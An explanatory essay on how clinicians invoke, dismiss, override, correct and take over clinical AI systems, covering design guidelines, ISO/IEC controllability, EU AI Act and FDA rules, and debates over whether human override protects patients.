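# Controllability of clinical AI: how users invoke, dismiss and correct a system, and why recovery from errors must be documented

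## What it means to invoke, dismiss and correct a clinical AI system

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to help staff diagnose patients, treat them or document their care. Some systems raise alerts when a patient seems to be getting worse. Others mark suspected disease on scans or microscope slides, write consultation notes from recordings, or answer doctors' questions in conversation. Newer systems, known as agents, plan several steps and draft orders in the patient's record. A few devices, such as automated insulin pumps, adjust treatment themselves.

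Controllability is the degree to which a person responsible for the patient can start a clinical AI system, refuse its advice, change what it produced, stop it and take over its work. It matters because all of these systems are sometimes wrong, and some errors leave much less time to act than others. A nurse can close a false alert in a second, but insulin can't be taken back once a pump has delivered it.

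### The controls

Invocation means calling on a system for an output, rather than receiving one unasked. Dismissal means closing or ignoring an output without acting on it. An override is a decision about the patient that departs from the system's output. Correction can mean either changing a wrong output or telling the system what was wrong so that it continues differently, and the two senses are easy to confuse. In a take-over, a person assumes control of a task that the system was performing by itself. Recovery, the broadest term, means returning the patient's care, the record and the system to a safe state after an error.

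What each control looks like depends on the system:

| | Sepsis alert | Image reader | Note-writing tool | Agent that drafts orders | Self-adjusting insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | A nurse opens a patient's risk score | A pathologist switches on the software's markings | A doctor starts the recording | A doctor asks for admission orders | The patient turns on automatic dosing |
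| Dismissal | The nurse closes the alert | The pathologist switches the markings off | The doctor discards the draft | The doctor closes the drafts unsigned | The patient ignores a suggested dose |
| Override | A doctor examines the patient and withholds antibiotics | The pathologist reports benign tissue where the software marked cancer | The doctor records a different diagnosis | The doctor orders a different drug | The patient chooses a different dose |
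| Correction | A nurse fixes a mistyped blood pressure and the score updates | The pathologist redraws an outlined region | The doctor changes a wrong drug name | The doctor mentions kidney disease and the agent redrafts | The patient enters a forgotten meal |
| Take-over | Staff go back to checking every patient on a schedule | The pathologist reads the slide unaided | The doctor writes the note | The doctor stops the agent and writes the remaining orders | The patient switches to manual dosing |
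| Recovery | The team treats a patient whose sepsis the alert missed and looks for the cause | The laboratory amends its report and the team revises the treatment | The doctor amends the note and tells colleagues who relied on it | The doctor cancels the order and finds out whether anyone gave the drug | The patient treats the low blood sugar and a clinician checks the pump |

A doctor who closes an infection alert without reading it has dismissed it. If the doctor first examines the patient and finds no infection, closing the alert overrides it. A log of clicks shows the same event in both cases. Software for reading medical images can be designed to distinguish them. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, on AI in cancer pathology, lists features common in the designs that researchers have tested: the pathologist first reads the slide without the software's markings, can then switch them on and off,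 and explicitly records an override when disagreeing with them.

A user can also override a system by handing the case to someone else. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* applies European rules for medical software to a partly autonomous system for prostate MRI, which sends uncertain scans to manual review. A user who notices poor image quality, or an output that does not fit the scan, should pass the case to a radiologist and record the reason.

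Correcting a system's output may not undo the effects of the error. Suppose a note-writing tool leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor restores it an hour later. The note is right again, but if a colleague has already prescribed from the earlier version, the patient may still be in danger. Recovery includes checking whether this has happened.

### Where the three-part scheme comes from

The grouping of invocation, dismissal and correction comes from research on office and consumer software. Interface designers disagreed over whether to build programs that sense what the user is doing and act on it, or better tools for people to operate directly. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, argued for combining the two approaches so that either the person or the machine could take the initiative.

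His example was LookOut, a program that scanned each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate and on the likely benefits and harms of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment. Four of Horvitz's twelve principles concern control. Users need an efficient way to start or end a service themselves, because the program will sometimes be wrong about whether to act. An unwanted offer should time out and be easy to refuse, so that a poor guess does little harm. When its estimate is uncertain, a program should do less and do it correctly (LookOut showed a whole week of the calendar when it could not identify the day). And users should be able to refine an imperfect result.

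Horvitz also gave a rule for acting unasked. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service, B the benefit of acting when the user does want it, and C the cost of acting when the user does not, both measured against doing nothing. Acting has the higher expected value when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which Horvitz writes as p*. If an interruption does little harm and might bring a large benefit, the threshold is low, and software that follows the rule will often interrupt users without helping them.

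Twenty years later Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, gathered 168 candidate recommendations from industry, the press and research and reduced them to 18 guidelines, eight of which map to Horvitz's principles. One draft guideline covered invocation, correction and dismissal together. The team then ruled out conjunctions, so that a designer could check each guideline separately, and the draft became three:

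- Guideline 7, on invocation: "Make it easy to invoke or request the AI system's services when needed."
- Guideline 8, on dismissal: "Make it easy to dismiss or ignore undesired AI system services."
- Guideline 9, on correction: "Make it easy to edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong."

Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt", applies when the system is unsure what the user wants. The system should then "engage in disambiguation or gracefully degrade" its services, which in practice means asking a question or doing less. Microsoft still publishes the wording of the first three unchanged in its toolkit for designers.

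To test the guidelines, the team used mailing lists at a large software company to recruit 49 people with experience in interface design or research. Each examined one feature of a popular product for places where it followed or broke each guideline. The 20 products came from rankings of apps, software and websites, and fell into ten categories such as email, navigation, web search and music recommendation. None was a clinical system, and the closest were activity trackers that count steps. After cleaning up the responses, the team had 313 examples of products following a guideline and 277 of products breaking one.

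The study is decent evidence that designers can recognise the guidelines in ordinary products. It did not measure whether people make fewer mistakes with products that follow the guidelines, or whether patient outcomes differ.

The choice of products also affected which guidelines stayed on the list. The draft had separate guidelines on telling the user when to take control and on falling back to a human. The team found few examples of either in the 13 products and features it inspected at that stage, judged both to be instances of Guideline 10 and removed them as separate items. Removing them seems reasonable for a photo organiser, but the ability to take over may be the most important control for an insulin pump or a surgical robot. Amershi and colleagues accept that areas such as robot-assisted surgery may need specialised guidelines.

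*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* derives its advice from an analysis of how the interaction between clinician and software could become unsafe, rather than from popular products. Its recommendations include a clear display of the system's status and reliability, explanations on request, and designs that encourage clinicians to question the output.

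### Controllability as an engineering property

A stop button works only if the system responds to it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) is a technical specification that covers the system's side of this control. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. The controller can be a human or another external agent, so a program that shuts down the AI system would count.

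The specification requires that the system be able to show its state to the controller. A sepsis alert that has crashed without anyone being able to tell does not meet this requirement. The system must also accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A pump that ignores the stop command fails here, even if it displays its dose rate.

In a transfer of control, one party releases the switches or functions it uses to control the system, and another takes them over. The transfer takes time, effort and other resources, and it may have side effects. ISO/IEC cautions that some side effects are irreversible and gives manufacturing as its example. A medical example is a drug that is already in the bloodstream.

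The specification also distinguishes working as specified from being safe. A credit-scoring system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed at its job without entering an unsafe state. A system can also fully meet its own specification while patients come to harm, which is the more worrying case in a hospital.

ISO/IEC describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but oversight also depends on the person doing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what the overseer needs: authority, skill, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the duty. A nurse who lacks permission to pause a system, for example, cannot control it even if the pause function works well. The paper's framework also accounts for the effort of intervening, the consequences of delay and the harm that a mistaken intervention could do.

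In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes that users should be able to change an automated process for a limited time or a single case, instead of stopping it outright. The process then resumes its normal course. The idea goes back to a 2017 paper by Herrmann and Schmidt. Herrmann's example is the emergency-brake assistant in trucks, which some drivers switch off where cars merge close in front of them and then forget to switch on again. A pause that expires by itself would avoid this problem. The hospital equivalent might be silencing an alert for one patient for two hours rather than turning it off for the ward.

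Herrmann distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. If staff keep making the same intervention, the settings probably need changing, but nobody will notice the pattern unless interventions are recorded. He sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort. For decisions about individual cases, the lowest level is rejecting an output until new information arrives, followed by changing the decision itself, and then changing the data or threshold behind it for that case. The upper three levels are experimenting with a change to see its effect, setting rules for certain future cases, and managing several cases that affect one another.

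The levels are based on a theory of how people plan their actions, and Herrmann did not test them in experiments. An interface of this kind is an attractive idea for a ward, but he reports that no complete one exists yet.

### A sepsis alert, worked through

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the condition. The alert fires for 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those without (its specificity).

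| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Alert stays silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alerts, 95 are false, so staff who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss about 70% of them. The alert may still be worthwhile under Horvitz's rule, with the probability that the patient has sepsis replacing the probability that the user wants the service. When the alert fires, the probability of sepsis is 40/135, or about 30%, so interrupting is worthwhile as long as the benefit of a true alert is more than about 2.4 times the harm of a false one (95 divided by 40). Most hospitals would probably accept that trade for a disease that kills, at least until the interruptions begin to wear down the staff. A high dismissal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of an alert's value.

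Staff cannot dismiss or correct an alert for the ten missed patients because the system never issued one. Even handling all 135 alerts correctly would not help these ten patients.

Being able to invoke the system helps less with missed sepsis than it did with LookOut. When LookOut failed to offer its calendar, the user knew that he wanted a meeting and could click the icon. Here nobody knows which of the 865 patients without an alert have sepsis, and a nurse who opens the score of one of the ten who do will see the same low number that kept the alert from firing, unless new measurements have come in. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them but cause more false alerts. Otherwise their safety depends on someone examining them without a prompt, or on a separate check that does not miss the same cases.

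### Three views of how far the controls protect patients

The first view is that a clinician's power to override the system is the safeguard. European law tends to support this view. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, oversight staff must have the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system.

The second view is that an override cannot be the last defence, because a person may approve a wrong output or never see the error. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint may meet procedural requirements while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

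The third view is that some systems should act without a clinician's approval because waiting for a person can delay or worsen treatment. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls this arrangement "human-out-of-the-loop".

They disagree first about whether clinicians can tell when a system is wrong. An override is of little use if clinicians can't. They also disagree about whether a system should give advice only when asked, how hard it should be to dismiss that advice, whether correcting the system makes the patient's care safe again, and what a hospital should record about an error and the recovery from it.

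## The view that a clinician's power to override is the safeguard

An AI system that only gives advice can't harm a patient unless someone relies on that advice. People who see the power to override as the safeguard want a clinician to decide whether to rely on it, because they think a clinician is best placed to catch a mistake.

Suppose software recommends a blood thinner for an 80-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat. Her record supports the advice. But she has just told her doctor that her stools have been black since Monday, which can mean bleeding in the gut, and nobody has written that down yet. The doctor holds off and orders tests. More accurate software would probably have given the same advice, since the black stools weren't in its data.

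The doctor also owes the patient a duty of care and must answer to the patient, her licensing body and sometimes a court. She can ask what the patient wants. She can also refuse the advice without knowing why the software went wrong, which is useful because developers can only test for failures they have thought of.

The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* comes close to adopting this view, since one of its stated aims is to ensure that "human-centered clinical judgment remains the primary safeguard for patient safety".

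### The five abilities in European law

The European Union has written the power to override into law in its AI Act. The Act places duties on a system's developer (the "provider") and on the hospital or practice that uses it (the "deployer"), with the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law that includes the amendments of July 2026.

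A developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks, especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, so under the law it supplements testing rather than replacing it. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. For example, it might build in a pause button and specify that a radiologist at the hospital must reread every scan the software marks as uncertain.

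The people whom the hospital puts in charge of oversight must then be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

People overseeing a clinical AI system must understand what it can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for faults and unexpected performance. For example, a nurse overseeing a sepsis alert might notice that a ward that normally gets ten alerts a day has had none since a software update.

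They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Act singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which describes most clinical AI. But its wording requires only awareness of the bias, and a radiologist who knows all about it can still miss a tumour that the software failed to mark.

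Clinicians who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. A sepsis score of 30 could mean a 30% chance of sepsis, or it could be a point on a scale that doesn't represent a probability. A doctor who confuses the two may treat the wrong patients even though the software works as designed.

The fourth ability is the main legal support for the first view. The overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A prescribing system that let doctors order only the recommended drug would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The Act does not mention letting the overseer tell the system what was wrong.

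Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. The developer has to work out in advance what that state is, and for an insulin pump it is not obvious. Cutting off all insulin protects a patient whose blood sugar is too low, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without any. A fixed background dose may be safer in that case.

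The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" prevents some unreasonable requirements, such as an emergency stop on software that only outlines a tumour. It also means a hospital cannot tell from Article 14 alone which controls it is entitled to.

When software identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 of the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The article has no such requirement for a cancer diagnosis.

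### What the developer must write and the hospital must arrange

A nurse can learn a system's limits only if somebody discloses them. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must come with clear and complete instructions for use. They must include:

- the system's purpose, the accuracy that the hospital can expect, and known circumstances that could affect it
- foreseeable uses and misuses that could endanger health
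- when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of patients and the input data it needs
- the oversight measures under Article 14, including any technical features that help people interpret the output
- planned changes to the system, and the maintenance it needs.

For the hypothetical sepsis alert described earlier, the instructions would list a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but a hospital can't tell from those figures alone how often its own staff will see false alerts. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, about 70% of the alerts are false. If only 10 have it, the alert fires for 8 of them and for 99 patients without sepsis, so about 93% are false. Staff at the second hospital would have good reason to dismiss a larger share of alerts, and a hospital that relied only on the developer's figures might mistake this for carelessness.

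The instructions are for the hospital, so a nurse on a night shift will know only what the hospital passes on. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to use the system as instructed and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

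The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. Suspension protects every patient whose case the system would have handled next, not just the one whose clinician overrides it. Article 26 also requires the hospital to keep logs and report serious incidents.

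Article 26 otherwise leaves hospitals free to organise oversight as they like. It sets no minimum time for checking an output and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. "Necessary support" could mean anything from protected time and a specialist on call to a printed card of instructions.

*The EU AI Act* cites an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act's obligations, with money and logistics among their worries. That figure reflects confidence rather than skill at overseeing a system. The guide reasonably argues that clinicians can't override a system sensibly without knowing how it fails, and that hospitals should therefore start training now.

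The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, relaxed a related duty in July 2026. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures that support staff in learning about it. The change affects the general duty in Article 4, not the training that Article 26 requires for overseers.

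### Which medical devices the duties cover, and from when

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, such as emergency patient triage. They did so because the technical standards that would spell out the requirements were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. Some hospital guides, including *The EU AI Act*, still give the old deadline of August 2026.

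A medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how the AI Act fits together with the rules for medical devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that, under this guidance, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III meet both conditions. Devices in class I, the lowest, meet them only if they are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments.

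Most AI medical devices are in class IIa or above, or in the corresponding classes for laboratory tests, according to Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*. The duties should therefore eventually apply to most of them. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so the duties may not cover some note-writing tools, even though a wrong drug name in a note can harm a patient.

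If a developer has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a sepsis alert in 2029 that does not meet Article 14.

It is also uncertain whether the duties in their present form will apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device regulations, which a European Parliament summary (2025) describes as a way to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, explains that the proposal would free AI devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later adopt specific rules for them.

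The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that in May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed in their deal on the Omnibus to keep medical devices fully under the AI Act. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit individual requirements where device law already protects people equally well. A separate bill would revise the device regulations, and the industry group MedTech Europe now calls that bill "the critical vehicle" for the concerns that the Omnibus left unresolved.

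### The American test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software helps decide whether the government regulates it as a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, interprets the four conditions for this exclusion:

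1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

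Software must meet all four conditions to avoid regulation as a device. An image reader remains a device no matter how well its output is explained, because it fails the first condition. Software that gives its recommendations to patients rather than professionals also remains a device, because it fails the third.

The fourth condition reflects the view that a clinician's power to override is the safeguard. Congress was willing to do without the regulator's check if doctors could check the basis of a recommendation and use their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by stating who the software is for, which data it needs, how they built and validated it, and which studies support it. It also recommends that the output show what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result.

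The FDA's test requires more than a doctor's power to refuse a recommendation, as two examples show. In both, the software gives doctors a list of options they are free to ignore. One program matches a patient with kidney failure to treatment options in published guidelines. It passes if it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient fits their criteria and indicates missing data. The other suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but it fails because doctors can't tell which information it used, how independent the test data were from the training data, or what drove the recommendation.

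Software for urgent decisions fails the test because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning, so the FDA treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and smoking may fall outside device regulation, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with a corrected one on 29 January. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte describes the revision as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior FDA review. The National Law Review notes that the agency also added language on urgency and automation to its account of the fourth condition, so makers of software for urgent decisions still face a high risk of regulation.

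Under its current guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program might name a specific antibiotic. The doctor must still be able to see why the program chose it, but has no alternative on the screen to compare it with, which can make independent review harder.

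A larger weakness is that the test depends on what the developer intends and discloses. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the information, but the exclusion doesn't depend on how often doctors read it. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may never open the page on validation studies, and the software would still not be a device.

### Advice without legal force

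The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together American clinicians, technology developers, patient advocates and others to agree on good practice. Its *Responsible AI Guide* (2024) describes keeping a human involved in decisions as generally preferable in healthcare and required for many applications. The guide also notes that governments and organisations have published more than 200 sets of AI guidelines, most of which remain too abstract to change anyone's daily work.

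*Proposed Policy Positions*, from the informatics association AMIA, supports the idea that qualified people should make the final clinical choices, with AI as a support tool. It separates four "loops" in which people can exercise control. Overrides happen in the clinical loop, where someone at the point of care accepts, changes or rejects an output. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the system. In the governance loop, an institution decides what to deploy and on what evidence. In the learning loop, people monitor performance and manage updates.

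AMIA thinks that a clinician's power to override is necessary but not enough. Many policies expect clinicians to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it during a consultation, although their years of training are in medicine, not computation. AMIA therefore asks for information about the training data, labels with indications and contraindications like those on drugs, and monitoring after deployment. It also wants people, and not just a second AI, to review a system's explanations and documentation. It wants more human oversight where the possible harm is greater, and the strictest regulation for systems that act by themselves.

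These documents differ greatly in legal force. *The EU AI Act* sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its rules on high-risk systems, while the AMIA document carries no fines.

| Document | Status | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Binding EU law, but not for medical devices until August 2028 | Fines for the developer or the hospital |
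| Cures Act's four conditions | Binding US law, in force | Software that misses one is a device if its purpose is medical |
| FDA guidance on those conditions | Not binding | A developer may show in another way that it meets the law |
| *MDCG 2025-6* | Guidance on EU law | No penalty of its own |
| CHAI's guide | Voluntary | None |
| AMIA's positions | Proposals to policymakers | None |

### Which premises are about facts

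Doctors have a legal and ethical duty of care that no experiment could refute, but a duty to catch errors doesn't make a doctor good at catching them. The rest of the argument depends on what happens in clinics, and some of it will be true only in some departments.

In the case of the woman with black stools, the clinician knew things the system didn't, but that isn't always so. A radiologist working from another city may have only the scan and a two-line referral. Software with access to ten years of records may hold more relevant facts than a doctor who met the patient five minutes ago.

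Clinicians must also notice when an output is wrong, without rejecting too many that are right. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those that the clinician catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly rejects. If every justified override leads to the right decision, the share of wrong decisions is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If the clinician followed every output, the share of wrong decisions would be e. The power to override therefore reduces errors only when ed is greater than (1 − e)f.

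Suppose that 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A doctor who follows all of them makes 50 wrong decisions. If she catches 30 of the errors but wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 correct recommendations, she makes 39. If she wrongly rejects 38, she makes 58, which is worse than never overriding the system. The more accurate the system is, the harder it is for her to improve on it. If only 10 recommendations were wrong and she caught all 10 but wrongly rejected 11 correct ones, she would make 11 wrong decisions, one more than if she had followed every recommendation.

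Errors differ in how much harm they do, so counting them is not enough. If wrongly rejecting a recommendation means a second blood test for the patient, while following a wrong one could kill, a hospital may sensibly accept more wrong rejections. But the two rates, d and f, have to come from studies of clinicians at work and cannot be set by law.

The American and European rules differ most in their assumptions about time. The FDA assumes that clinicians often lack the time to review advice in an emergency, and that urgency makes automation bias worse. The second claim is plausible, but the FDA cites only one paper for it, from a 2004 aerospace conference, which is weak support for a rule about hospitals. A shortage of time is a reason for the regulator to step in under the American rules, whereas the European rules rely on the overseer's abilities even in urgent cases, with measures that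 suit the risks and the context.

Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that a doctor doesn't always need to review the software's reasoning to overrule it, because she can examine the patient instead. When a sepsis alert fires, an examination may be quicker and more informative than reading about the algorithm. It works less well for checking a prediction about next week, because the patient may not show any signs yet.

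Clinicians must also be free in practice to refuse a recommendation. A junior doctor may have the legal right to reject one and still follow it because her supervisor expects her to, or because she fears blame if she turns out to be wrong. The AI Act helps only in part, because it secures authority for the people the hospital assigns to oversight, who need not be the people treating the patient. A hospital could assign oversight to a small team that reviews the system every month, and the doctor who receives the system's advice might not be on that team.

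## The view that an override cannot be the last defence

Critics of relying on the override argue that it protects patients only if the hospital has given clinicians what they need to use it. They also object that relying on clinicians makes them responsible for errors that the developer has much more power to prevent. More staff and better training could meet the first objection but not the second, because a doctor with plenty of time would still be answering for the faults of someone else's product.

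### What a clinician needs in order to override

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician isn't enough to make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

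The abilities listed in the AI Act also include knowing a system's limits. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) adds that clinicians must be able to inspect the clinical information behind an output. A hospital would have to train staff before they first use a system and again when an update changes it. In an interview with Michigan Law, law professor W. Nicholson Price said that young doctors now learn to look for algorithmic errors, but that many physicians trained before this was taught.

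Training has limits because some errors are invisible from the bedside. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) retells one of Price's examples. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays performed well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had picked up features of the first hospital's physical environment. A doctor elsewhere could not have discovered this from one X-ray, but her hospital could have by running the software on its past X-rays and comparing the results with the final diagnoses.

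Time is harder to provide, since most hospitals buy these systems partly to save it. *Artificial intelligence in health care: accountability and safety* (2020) describes a dilemma in which the system adds little value if clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, but they accept its advice blindly if they don't.

Suppose a doctor writes 15 discharge summaries a day, at ten minutes each, and the hospital buys a tool that drafts them. Skimming a draft takes her two minutes, while checking every statement against the record takes eight. She would save two hours a day by skimming but only half an hour by checking properly, so a hospital that bought the tool expecting to save two hours a day has in effect planned for her to skim.

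The dilemma isn't always this severe. A radiologist can check whether a marked spot is really a nodule much faster than she could search the whole scan. Hospitals can also direct their clinicians' attention selectively. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) suggests that administrative tasks might need only an audit afterwards, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls in advance. But giving clinicians more time doesn't guarantee that they will check more carefully. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that they may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs.

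*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions give clinicians authority by defining who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. *Beyond Automation* (2026) adds escalation pathways, which for a junior doctor on a night shift might mean a named consultant she can ring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Ranking doctors by cases closed per hour, for example, weakens the authority that a department's written policy gives them.

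Whether a doctor can intervene in practice depends most on the product. An agent may already have taken several steps by the time a doctor looks at it. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a 2026 interview study, suggests that overseers may need to see the agent's current state, what it has already done, what it will do next, and the conditions for stopping it. A doctor who sees only a draft prescription can't tell whether the agent has also messaged the pharmacy. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that doctors must also be able to carry on safely without the system. The hospital therefore has to keep a fallback and give staff enough practice in using it.

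Some of this is possible only before the hospital signs a contract, because training nurses to use a system doesn't add a pause function that the developer left out. The framework in the *npj Digital Medicine* commentary therefore starts with procurement and continues through deployment and monitoring until the hospital retires the system.

A case from London shows how an override can fail even after someone has noticed the error. In the summer of 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties who didn't have diabetes received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. The newsletter rationals reports in *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* that he had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Anima Health's AI tool, Annie, had produced a summary that included likely angina, type 2 diabetes, a list of drugs and a hospital that doesn't exist. A staff member who prepares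 such summaries had spotted problems in the draft, but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version.

The account is second-hand and covers a single patient, but this reviewer seems to have had the knowledge to recognise the error and the authority to correct it. Software that locked the rejected draft would probably have helped more than another training course.

### Responsibility without control

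An NHS representative called the false diabetes entry "a one-off case of human error", although the software had invented the diagnosis. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that when a partly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take most of the blame despite having had limited control over the failure.

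In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026), David Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the arrangement is shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who sees a lump while examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient comes to harm and she may be liable for the delay. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, describes the same dilemma in a paper that Phillips (2026) reports in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*.

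A needless biopsy mainly hurts the patient, while a missed cancer hurts the patient and may also ruin the doctor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless biopsy does one unit of harm and that finding a cancer early does 19 units of good. By the rule Horvitz used for interruptions, a biopsy is worthwhile for the patient when the probability of cancer is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer count double in the doctor's mind, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 38), or about 2.6%. Patients whose risk lies between the two thresholds then get a biopsy that on average does them more harm than good. The same happens with other figures, as long as doctors fear blame for missed cancers more than for needless biopsies.

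Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex systems. They attribute this reliance on clinicians to the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization, all of which, they write, recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs. That claim goes further than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require a clinician to approve each output.

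How far responsibility has moved depends on the jurisdiction. The charge fits American law best, because of its exclusion for software whose advice a doctor can review. It fits the AI Act less well, because developers of high-risk systems will keep extensive duties. Phillips reports that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act. A patient harmed by stand-alone software may therefore have to prove negligence, and the doctor is the obvious person to sue. The law there isn't settled, and the Law Commission plans a review.

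There is less evidence on whether developers exploit the arrangement. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* accuses manufacturers of shifting risk onto clinicians and using them to keep products in a low device class. Hardian advises such companies, so it knows the industry, but it also earns money by helping them make bolder claims.

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues take the objection beyond liability. They argue that human oversight serves "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", and give three connected reasons. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale. And a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, will tend to miss harms to people disadvantaged in more than one way, such as elderly migrant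 women.

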